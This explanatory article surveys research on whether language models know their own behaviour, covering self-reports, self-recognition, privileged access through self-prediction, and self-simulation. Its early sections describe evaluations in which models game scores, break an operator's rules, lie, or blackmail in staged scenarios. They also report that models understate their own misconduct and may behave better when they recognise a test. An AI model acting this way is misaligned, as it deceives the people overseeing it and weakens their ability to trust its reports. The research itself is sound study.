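- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules while acting as its booking agent
- handing the airline's customer over to a human
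- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, in staged scenarios

The tests covered nine networks from six companies. Six of the networks were small or mid-sized models. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were each tested once with reasoning switched off and once with a low level of reasoning, which made twelve model entries in total.

In the pushback evaluation, for example, the researchers took questions from 57 school and university subjects and measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject after the user disagreed. They also described the situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. They then correlated the forecasts with the measured rates across the subjects held back for the final test. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with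 the behaviour, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that gives the same figure for every subject scores 0 because it has not distinguished between them.

The correlation for this direct question was 0.04, averaged over all models and evaluations. In a more generous version, the researchers showed the model the exact test items, asked it to forecast its response to each, and averaged the forecasts. This raised the correlation to 0.24, which corresponds to about 6 percent of the variation in behaviour.

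A correlation of 0.24 might still reflect a little self-knowledge. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same and changed whom the question was about. In one control, they asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. In another, they replaced the model's own answers with the average of the other models' forecasts about themselves. The table shows how well each set of answers predicted the tested model's behaviour.

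| Information given | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The generic question gives the model no reason to consult self-knowledge, but the model can still use everything it knows about assistants. If its forecasts had depended on self-knowledge, the generic question should have made them worse. The forecasts did not get worse with the exact items, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the advantage of asking about "you" was −0.10 to +0.03.

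A model asked about AI agents in general may use itself as the example, as people do when asked what "most people" would do. The generic answers would then contain self-knowledge too, and the comparison would miss it. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions without the word "you", which made no difference when the model was shown the exact items. A model could still use itself as the example after this rewriting.

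The other models' answers are a better check on this, because they cannot reflect the tested model's self-knowledge. Their average predicted the tested model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Averaging removes some random error, which gave the other models a slight advantage, so Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models. Models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of the other models. If the answers reflected each model's own peculiarities, the first correlation should have been clearly higher than the second.

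Models could also have had nothing peculiar to know. If they all gave in on the same subjects, generic knowledge would be the whole story. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the noise ceiling. The ceiling is the correlation that a perfect forecaster would get, and it is below 1 because the measured rates are themselves uncertain. With twenty questions per subject, a model that gives in 30 percent of the time could easily show a rate of 20 or 40. The researchers simulated repeated measurements to find the ceiling for each model on each evaluation. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations, either because the measurements were too noisy or because the model never showed the behaviour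 at all.

The share of reliable variation that was specific to the model was about 4 percent for accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where models do poorly on the same subjects, and about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules. The airline result is hard to interpret because it covers only seven conditions and the model sees only the start of a long interaction. The discrimination evaluation is a cleaner test because it has 33 conditions, each decision takes one reply, and about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model. In that evaluation, with the exact items, asking a model about itself gave a correlation of 0.26, asking it about AI agents in general gave the same, and the average of the other models' answers gave 0.29.

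Other evidence directly supports the view that self-reports draw on general knowledge of AI. In a preliminary analysis of the smaller models, their self-reports about discrimination correlated with one another at 0.74 but with their own behaviour at only 0.35. The models' descriptions of themselves were much the same description of an AI assistant.

Blandfort and Pawar also tested inference from outputs by giving models a record of their measured behaviour under other conditions. This raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst given the same record, reached 0.28. Sonnet 4 could be a better analyst, so the researchers also had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. Bem's theory would predict this, since behaviour is equally good evidence whoever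 reads it.

### The flattering bias

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On multiple-choice accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher when they had only the description.

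The wording of the question seems to affect the kind of answer a model gives. When asked how often it would misbehave, a model tends to state a principle, such as "I would not", and answer zero, but when asked about AI agents in general, it estimates a frequency. Among the six smaller models, 72 percent of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of answers about AI agents in general. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, every model, large or small, answered zero for every situation when given only the description.

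Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question as a less biased substitute. It brought the average answer closer to the measured rates, but the typical error stayed about the same, at 27 percentage points for the generic question and 25 for the direct one. The models' forecasts of how often they themselves would choose wrong answers for points were on average only 2 percentage points too low, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 too high. The generic question is safer for someone worried about false reassurance, but it can make a model look worse than it is.

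### What the null result cannot rule out

A model may know more than it reports. If it always answers zero because its training discourages admitting to misconduct, its answers will not correlate with its behaviour, whatever it knows. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique designed for embarrassing questions, in which the model reports only how many items on a list apply to it, but this recovered nothing. When they asked the question in slang and added that models do this sort of thing all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave varied answers about forbidden tools, which correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The rewording did not work for other models, and Maverick's answers could have come from general knowledge of AI. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from misreporting.

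A small model-specific signal may also exist. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, forecasts made from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from the discrimination and pushback evaluations. It could reflect modest self-knowledge, or an understanding of the items that the other models' average behaviour does not reflect.

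One preliminary result suggests where such a signal might come from. When models saw the exact multiple-choice items and forecast how another, named model would do, their forecasts fit their own performance (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question apparently triggers some of the processing needed to answer it, and this processing influences the forecast. That would be a form of self-simulation, though the model would not be treating it as information about itself. Blandfort and Pawar initially found a self-advantage on these items, but it did not reappear in the final test.

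The results for larger models are also less certain than the overall result. Their direct self-reports were 0.02 better than those of the smaller models, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is possible. All the models used little or no reasoning. Some may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual, which would make a truthful forecast look wrong.

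Finally, the study is about rates across many prompts, so a model that could forecast its next answer to one prompt might still do badly. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning can teach models to make such forecasts without improving their forecasts of rates. Still, the null result makes it unlikely that current models draw on much knowledge of themselves in particular when asked in the ordinary way how they tend to behave.

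### Recognising one's own text

A model can learn about itself from its outputs only if it treats them as its own. In a chat, the format marks which turns belong to the assistant, so the model doesn't need to recognise its own writing. It would need to if the labels were missing or wrong, for example when it came across its old answers on a web page. *Strangers to Themselves* notes that trained classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text, so the text contains the information needed to do this.

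Bai and colleagues found that models mostly fail to recognize their own writing. Each of their ten models wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model then judged whether it had written each of the texts, including those by the other models. The models were right 82 percent of the time on the short texts and 72 percent on the long ones, but a model could have scored 90 percent by always answering no. The lowest score, 11.4 percent, is close to the 10 percent a model would get by claiming every text.

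When Bai and colleagues asked the ten models which of them had written a text, accuracy was about 10 to 11 percent, against 10 percent by chance. Between 94 and 98 percent of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40 percent of the texts. The models' written reasoning suggests that they relied on general knowledge about AI, some of it wrong, rather than familiarity with their own style. They associated good writing with a few famous companies and chose accordingly. In one case GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model.

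Reluctance to claim authorship may explain part of the failure. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should answer no because claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have trained models not to recognise themselves.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, reached a different conclusion by measuring the models' probabilities instead of asking for a verdict. They used entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token and high when many tokens seem possible:

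H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

The entropy of a choice between two letters is 0.50 when their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.69 when they are equally likely. Five models with 27 to 72 billion weights answered the same twenty prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights, and absent in a larger model, OLMo 3, before post-training.

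G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, a term that may be too strong. A model's own text consists mostly of words to which the model assigns high probability. G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising text makes a model more confident about what follows, and that they could raise or lower the model's entropy by adjusting the activations that track surprise. A model could therefore be more confident on its own text just because the text is predictable, without representing it as its own.

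They also found a case of explicit recognition. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with "Haggis is". Afterwards they asked it whether someone else had written the opening. In the five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth, although the answer was unchanged. The model seems to have compared the answer with a topic it had already chosen when it read the request. This is closer to inner monitoring than to inference from outputs, since a reader with only the text could not make the comparison.

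The two studies can both be right. Bai and colleagues asked models to judge who wrote a text presented on its own, with no stored plan to compare it with. G. and Lindsey found that the explicit reports did not depend on the activations that track surprise, so a model may be measurably more confident on its own text yet unable to use that confidence to identify the author. However, G. and Lindsey used older, openly available models, while Bai and colleagues used mostly newer commercial ones, and neither group gave the same models both tests.

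## Privileged access: predicting oneself better than an outsider can

A person has privileged access to something when she knows it better than an outsider does, however she comes to know it. For example, a woman usually knows what is in her coat pocket better than a stranger does. She may feel the keys through the cloth, remember putting them there, or have a list at home that the stranger has never seen. For a language model, the fair comparison is with an outsider that has comparable data and computing power.

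Privileged access is therefore the result of a comparison, and several mechanisms could produce it. A model might beat the outsider by simulating its own choice, by monitoring its internal states, or by using facts about itself from training data that the outsider never saw. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the model knows about itself. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has no privileged access if the outsider does equally well.

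*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists privileged access among the field's core hypotheses. It connects the hypothesis to earlier attempts to build programs that explain their own decisions, citing MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. Such programs could display the rules they had followed. A language model has no list of rules to display, but its activations may contain information about its computation that it could learn to put into words.

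### The self-prediction test

Binder and colleagues designed the test that has become standard. It compares how well two models, M1 and M2, predict M1's behavior.

1. The researchers give M1 an ordinary prompt and record its answer. For example, M1 might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji".
2. They turn the result into a question about a property of the answer, such as what the second character of M1's response to that prompt would be. Here the correct reply is "u".
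3. They fine-tune M1 on 30,000 questions of this kind, together with the correct replies.
4. They fine-tune M2 on the same number of examples, which also describe M1's behaviour.
5. They ask both models about M1's answers to prompts from datasets that neither model saw in training.

The questions are about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just respond to the prompt. Neither model may write a chain of thought. The outsider has studied M1's past behaviour but cannot try M1 out.

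Binder and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now old models. The table shows how often two of them, after training, correctly predicted their own behavior and each other's.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Testing in both directions helps because one model may be a better predictor and one may be harder to predict. Suppose that each accuracy is the sum of the target's predictability, the predictor's skill and a bonus *b* for predicting oneself. Adding the two self-predictions and subtracting the two cross-predictions then cancels everything except the bonus:

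2*b* = (48.5 + 49.4) − (31.8 + 36.6) = 29.5

So the bonus is just under 15 percentage points. GPT-3.5 also predicted itself better than an outsider did, but only by 0.8 points.

When Binder and colleagues varied how many examples of Llama's behaviour GPT-4o was trained on, its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000, which suggests that the outsider wasn't simply short of examples. M1's advantage also doesn't seem to come from earlier knowledge of itself, such as facts memorised from its training data. Before the self-prediction training, GPT-4o was right about itself only 32.6 percent of the time, slightly better than always giving the most common answer to each type of question, and the other models did no better than that. M1's advantage remained when the researchers chose prompts on which the trained and untrained models gave equally varied answers, so it probably doesn't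 come only from the training making M1's behaviour more predictable.

M1's probability forecasts are some of the best evidence that it used more than its training examples. Suppose that a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The ideal forecast for the second letter is 70 percent "a" and 30 percent "e", but the training examples contained only the most likely reply. Binder and colleagues sampled twenty answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the real probabilities with the forecasts. For second letters in a task about animals, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The improvement was smaller when Llama forecast other properties.

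The advantage did not extend to every behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a test of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5 percent of the time. Both did much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself. The trained models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review. Of all these tasks, predicting sycophancy is the closest to what people want to know about an assistant.

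### Predictions after a change in behaviour

To test whether self-predictions track changes in behaviour, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts. The fine-tuning data included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. The fine-tuning also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. On those prompts, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

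A stored description of the old GPT-4o would have produced the opposite pattern. The experiment compares a model with its earlier version, not with an outsider, so it is evidence of tracking more than of privileged access. At least 42.9 percent of the predictions matched neither the new behaviour nor the old, so the tracking was far from complete. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

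*Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines when a model's explanations of itself keep up with changes like this. Its experiments varied how often the explanations in the training data agreed with the model's behaviour at that moment in training. When at least 70 percent agreed, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60 percent or below, they fitted neither. A model can therefore learn to describe its present behaviour from examples that are partly wrong, provided enough of them are right.

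### The similarity objection

Friends with similar tastes can order for each other in a restaurant by picking what they would like themselves, and this works better the more alike they are. A language model could predict other models in the same way, by giving the answer that seems most natural to it. Its predictions would be more accurate for models like itself, and most accurate for itself. It would therefore predict itself better than an outsider could, even if it had no special way to find out what it would do.

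The 15-point bonus does not resolve this objection, because it measures how well the predictor and the target match, and two different models that strongly resemble each other could also produce a bonus. Llama 70B and GPT-4o come from different companies, so the outsider in each comparison was not closely related to the target.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included models that are nearly twins. Their 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the researchers measured which sentence a model was more likely to produce:

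Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model for a judgement, such as which of the two sentences was better English. A second score, Meta, was the difference between the log probabilities of the two possible replies. When a question contained both sentences, they averaged over the two orders so that a preference for the first option would cancel out.

If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's Meta scores should fit its own Direct scores better than they fit its twin's. In simplified form, the analysis for a judging model A and a target model B was

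r(Meta of A, Direct of B) = β₀ + β₁ · r(Direct of A, Direct of B) + β₂ · [A = B]

where r is a correlation and the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β₁ captures the effect of similarity, and β₂ captures any extra advantage from being the same model. To take invented numbers, a model's judgements might correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities and at 0.10 with those of an unrelated model. That looks like self-knowledge until one finds that they also correlate at 0.20 with its twin's.

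On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's judgements did not fit its own probabilities significantly better than they fit the probabilities of its twin, its own version before or after instruction training, or another model in its family. The fit was significantly worse only for unrelated models, by 0.03. Once similarity between models was controlled for, being the same model gave no further advantage.

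In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continued a text. Some texts came from Wikipedia and the news, and others were grammatical nonsense or random strings of words. Nonsense has no correct continuation for all models to agree on, so any advantage a model has in predicting itself should be easier to detect there, but none appeared.

Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that Binder and colleagues got a different result because they fine-tuned their models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity between models. Fine-tuning alone could explain much of the difference, since their models also predicted themselves poorly before it. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25 even within a single model, which left little signal in which to find an advantage.

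Another difference is that the linguistic study asked models about English, whereas Binder and colleagues asked them about themselves. A model with perfect knowledge of its own probabilities should still call a sentence ungrammatical if English speakers would reject it. The linguistic study shows that grammaticality judgements are a poor guide to a model's probabilities, which matters to linguists who use them that way, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would report if asked about itself.

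Similarity and self-simulation can also describe the same process. If a model predicts itself by running its own computation, the same method will work on other models, including a twin, to the extent that they compute the same thing. If the model predicts itself and its twin equally well, the information it uses is not unique to one set of weights, but that result doesn't show how the model got the information.

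A deflationary account also fits these results. The fine-tuning may have taught M1 to treat "What would the second letter of your answer be?" as "What is the second letter of the answer?" M1 would then work out an answer as usual and report its second letter, without representing the answer as its own. It would still predict M1's answers more accurately than M2 does, because the answer it worked out would usually be the one it gives.

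*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. On this view, the advantage does not require explicit awareness of how the model processes information.

### Near relatives as explainers

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can explain their internal workings, and included closely related models in the test. They started with features from Llama 3.1 8B. Features here are directions in the activations that respond to particular kinds of input, such as the names of cities. The researchers inserted each feature into an explainer model's input as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to describe what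 activates the feature.

The table shows two scores for each explainer, both on a scale up to 100. The first measures how closely the explainer's descriptions of new features match reference descriptions. The second measures how well its descriptions of whole activations, which it did not see in training, predict where those activations are strong.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
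| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger 70B Llama explained it, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did just as well. The 70B model's activations are longer lists of numbers, so the researchers added a layer to convert the target's activations into a form the larger model could take in. When they first trained this layer to align the two models' activations, the larger model improved a great deal (last two rows). Much of the target's advantage therefore seems to come from the way it encodes information, which its close relatives share.

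Li and colleagues treat this as support for privileged access, and it is useful to anyone choosing an explainer. With 0.8 percent of the training features, the target had reached 71 percent of its final score on reference descriptions, while Qwen had reached 35 percent of its own final score. But the result also fits the similarity objection well. If a predecessor can explain a model's features as accurately as the model itself can, privileged access is more a property of a model family than of an individual model.

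Two further tasks tested how well Qwen3 8B and an outsider, Llama 3.1 8B, could predict Qwen's behavior. In the first, both models predicted what Qwen would output if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from another prompt, such as a sentence about Rome instead of Paris. In the second, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and both models predicted whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen's predictions were exactly right 64.0 percent of the time on the first task and 83.4 percent on the second, compared with 54.1 and 58.1 percent for Llama's.

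This comparison included no other model related to Qwen, so similarity could explain these gaps too. The word "self" is also slightly imprecise, because Li and colleagues kept the target fixed while they trained the explainer. Each model therefore learned to explain itself as it was before that training.

### Explanations that help someone else

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its next answer. In one task, the model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it.

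The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the gain from a model's own explanations ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

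Any sensible explanation might have helped, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They compared only the top three models of each family. A model's own explanations were consistently more useful, and the difference in gain ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5.

However, most of the benefit remained when outsiders' explanations replaced the models' own. For GPT-5, the gain fell from 35.9 percent to 31.7 percent. If the predictor starts from an accuracy of 70 percent, this difference amounts to about 1.3 fewer correct predictions per hundred.

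Part of the difference may come from the chain of thought. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can use that reasoning in its explanation, while the outsider never sees it. Gemma 3, the only family in the study that does not reason this way, still had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five. All the replacement explanations also came from other families, so a closely related model might have done as well as the model itself. Unlike M2 in the original test, these outsiders had no training on the model's behaviour, which makes them a weaker comparison.

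Even a model with privileged access can give misleading explanations of its own behavior. Between 5 and 15 percent of the self-explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve, which contradicted its explanation.

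### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues extended the test to behaviour that arises in ordinary use. They had one model search another's responses for something unexpected and then edit the prompt to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misdescribed a short function that generates random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

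The researchers used thousands of such experiments as training data. They showed a model a conversation and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change a certain behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less.

The comparison with an outsider used two copies each of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. One copy of each model was trained on 23,944 examples about itself, and the other on the same number of examples about the other model. On about 1,500 new questions about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama, neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it. All four trained predictors approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had seen only the conversation. The training had therefore taught the models something that an outsider could learn equally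 well.

This is puzzling because Li and colleagues had found a large self-advantage for Qwen over an 8-billion-weight Llama when the edit removed a hint. Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why the results differ and offer two possibilities. Privileged access may be fragile, as the earlier tie on sycophancy suggests, or a model may have to learn the target's general habits before any private information can improve its predictions. Those habits take few examples to learn when there is only one kind of hint, but 23,944 examples may not be enough for thousands of different behaviours.

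### Why the tasks give different results

A self-advantage can appear only where models differ. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model knows its own answer with probability *a*, and an outsider knows its own equally well. If the two models agree on a fraction *q* of questions, an outsider that simply reports its own answer will be right about the model with probability *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*), assuming that its errors are unrelated to whether the models agree. The model's advantage is then

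*a* − [*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)] = (1 − *q*)(2*a* − 1)

If *a* is 75 percent, the advantage is 25 percentage points when the models agree on half the questions, but only 5 when they agree on 90 percent of them. Binder and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that different models answer differently, so a large advantage was possible in their test.

Research on whether models know when they are right usually leaves less room for an advantage in predicting oneself, because models tend to find the same questions difficult. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B learned to predict their own and each other's correctness on multiple-choice questions. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself, and Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that, on full test sets, classifiers that predicted a model's correctness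 from its own activations had little or no advantage over those that used another model's activations.

Binder and colleagues point out that a model can work out the second letter of its own answer from the answer alone, but whether the answer is true also depends on the world. A model could have perfect access to what it would answer and still be no better than an outsider at judging whether that answer is right.

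The amount of computation probably matters too. A model can work out a next word or the letter of a multiple-choice answer within a single forward pass and use it in its prediction. In the prompt-edit task, the model must predict in one word how the frequency of some behaviour would change across many long responses, without first writing out any of them. If the advantage depends on working out the answer internally, it should be large for hints and small or absent for edits to ordinary conversations, which is what the two studies found. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies also differed in other ways.

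The choice of outsider can by itself create or remove an advantage. *Strangers to Themselves* argues that the actual behaviour of other models is a stronger control than an imitator that has learned from a limited number of examples. Sometimes a much simpler outsider is enough to remove the advantage. Other researchers had derived labels from a model's activations and treated its ability to predict those labels as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, without the model's processing of them in context, and the classifiers matched or exceeded the model's accuracy.

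Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. One of those conditions is that researchers can check the answer. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could settle their questions by running the model, and anyone could likewise test a hint's effect by removing it from the prompt. Self-prediction would be most useful in situations that nobody can stage in advance, but there researchers have no correct answers for training the model or checking its predictions.

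## Self-simulation: finding out what one would do by running the same computation

A person asked whether she believes it will rain tomorrow usually thinks about the clouds and the forecast, not about herself. The philosopher Gareth Evans wrote in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that to say whether he believed there would be a third world war, he would consider the same facts about the world as he would to say whether there would be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because a person looks through the question about her belief to the question about the world.

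In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Alex Byrne turned Evans's observation into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. A person can apply this rule to tomorrow's rain only after concluding that it will rain, so her belief about what she believes is true even if the day turns out dry. The rule works for her even though tomorrow's rain is poor evidence of anyone's opinions today. It would often fail if she applied it to a neighbour, because he may have reached a different conclusion. She therefore knows her own beliefs better than his, without observing anything inside herself.

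A policy also covers situations that have not come up, and simulation theory is a better model for these. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory in the 1980s, proposed that people predict a decision by imagining the situation and letting their own decision-making run, without acting on the result. A woman who wonders what she would do if she heard footsteps in the basement can imagine the footsteps and find herself deciding to phone the police, without needing a theory of how people react to burglars.

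Gordon and Goldman disagree about the last step. Goldman thinks that she needs some form of introspection to recognise the imagined decision as hers. Gordon thinks that she can go straight from the decision to saying "I would phone the police", much as Evans goes straight from the facts about war to a statement of his belief. If Gordon is right, the deflationary account of self-prediction, on which a model just works out an answer and reports its second letter, is a weaker objection than it seems, because people would often learn about themselves in the same way.

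Simulation can give the wrong answer in cases where Byrne's rule cannot. Someone who imagines hearing footsteps and decides to phone the police might freeze when she hears real ones. A language model has one advantage here, because the same weights would run both the simulation and the real choice, while an outsider has to approximate those weights from examples of the model's behavior. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access for this reason, though they would not call it introspection.

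### Two hops in one forward pass

Binder and colleagues speculate that their trained models predict themselves by self-simulation, but they did not look inside the networks. On this account, a model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would first compute "Fuji", the word it would have written, and then take the "u".

Both hops have to fit into one forward pass, which would need to go roughly as follows:

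1. The early layers combine the tokens of the quoted sentence, so that the activations at "Mount" come to represent a phrase about a mountain's summit.
2. By some middle layer *n*, those activations represent "Fuji". The network does part of this work anyway, because it computes a prediction of the next token at every position in a text.
3. In the following layers, attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, carries "Fuji" to the end of the prompt. The activations there already represent the request for a second character.
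4. By layer *n* + *k*, the activations at the end represent "u", and the network gives that token a high probability.

For the second hop, the network has to have learned how "Fuji" is spelled, because it handles the word as lists of numbers, not as four letters.

The first hop also cannot be a complete run of the network. Information in a forward pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so if the model reached "Fuji" in the last layer, no layers would be left to find the "u". *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out more generally that language models cannot run themselves internally to see what they would output, so they must estimate it. Self-simulation within a forward pass is therefore a shortened run, and will be accurate only when the model reaches its answer early. Fine-tuning might help by making the answer available in earlier layers or by training later layers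 to locate it.

Some of the behavioural evidence fits this account. In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online discussion of the experiment, the researchers report that models are much better at reproducing a whole answer than at stating a property of it. GPT-3.5 could reproduce its answers fairly well but had trouble extracting the property, as if it could make the first hop but not the second. This would explain why its advantage over an outsider was so small. However, reproducing an answer may not require self-prediction. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* describes a failure in which a model that should predict its response to a message responds to the message instead.

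The models' probability forecasts are better evidence. They were fairly accurate for the second and third most likely answers as well as the first, although the training examples contained only the most likely answer. Binder and colleagues conclude that the first hop passes on a range of possible answers with their probabilities, not just "Fuji".

### Looking for the hops inside a network

Other researchers have found each part of the mechanism in networks doing different tasks. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used questions that chain up to four facts, such as where the employer of someone's teacher was born. Simple classifiers could read the intermediate answers from the activations, and the network computed them one after another in successive layers. The researchers also swapped in activations from questions with a different intermediate answer, to test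 whether the network relied on the intermediate answers. They used a model with a hundredfold training budget for this test, because models need a great deal of data to learn such chains. This need for data may be why self-prediction was so poor before fine-tuning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a case closer to that of Mount Fuji. It studies Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and finds that some of them represent a word such as "accountant" before writing it, which causes them to write "an" instead of "a". The network thus uses the opening sound of a word it has not yet written to choose the next token. This ability increased with model size.

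Neither study asked a model about itself. To test the mechanism directly, researchers could look for "Fuji" in the middle layers while the model answers the question about the second character, and then replace it with "Everest". If the model works in two hops, its answer should change from "u" to "v", and change back when they restore "Fuji". Without such a test, the two hops are a plausible mechanism that networks have the components for, but other mechanisms could also explain the results. For example, fine-tuning might teach a model to associate certain kinds of prompt directly with certain letters, without finding the word first.

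Naphade and colleagues tried to show how such an ability could arise without training on questions about the self. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 500 ordinary questions to use an arbitrary word as the first or second word of each answer. Afterwards, the model was also better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never seen in training. Self-simulation would predict this, but the test was easy because the researchers allowed the model to output only the 50 words used in the fine-tuning. A model could therefore answer correctly just by giving the word it now associated with the question.

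### Writing out a trial answer

A model that is allowed to reason in writing can simulate itself much more easily. It can write "Near the summits of Mount Fuji", look at the last word and report that its second letter is "u". This is inference from outputs, except that the model produces the evidence on purpose. It also works for long answers, because the model can write a whole story before naming its main character.

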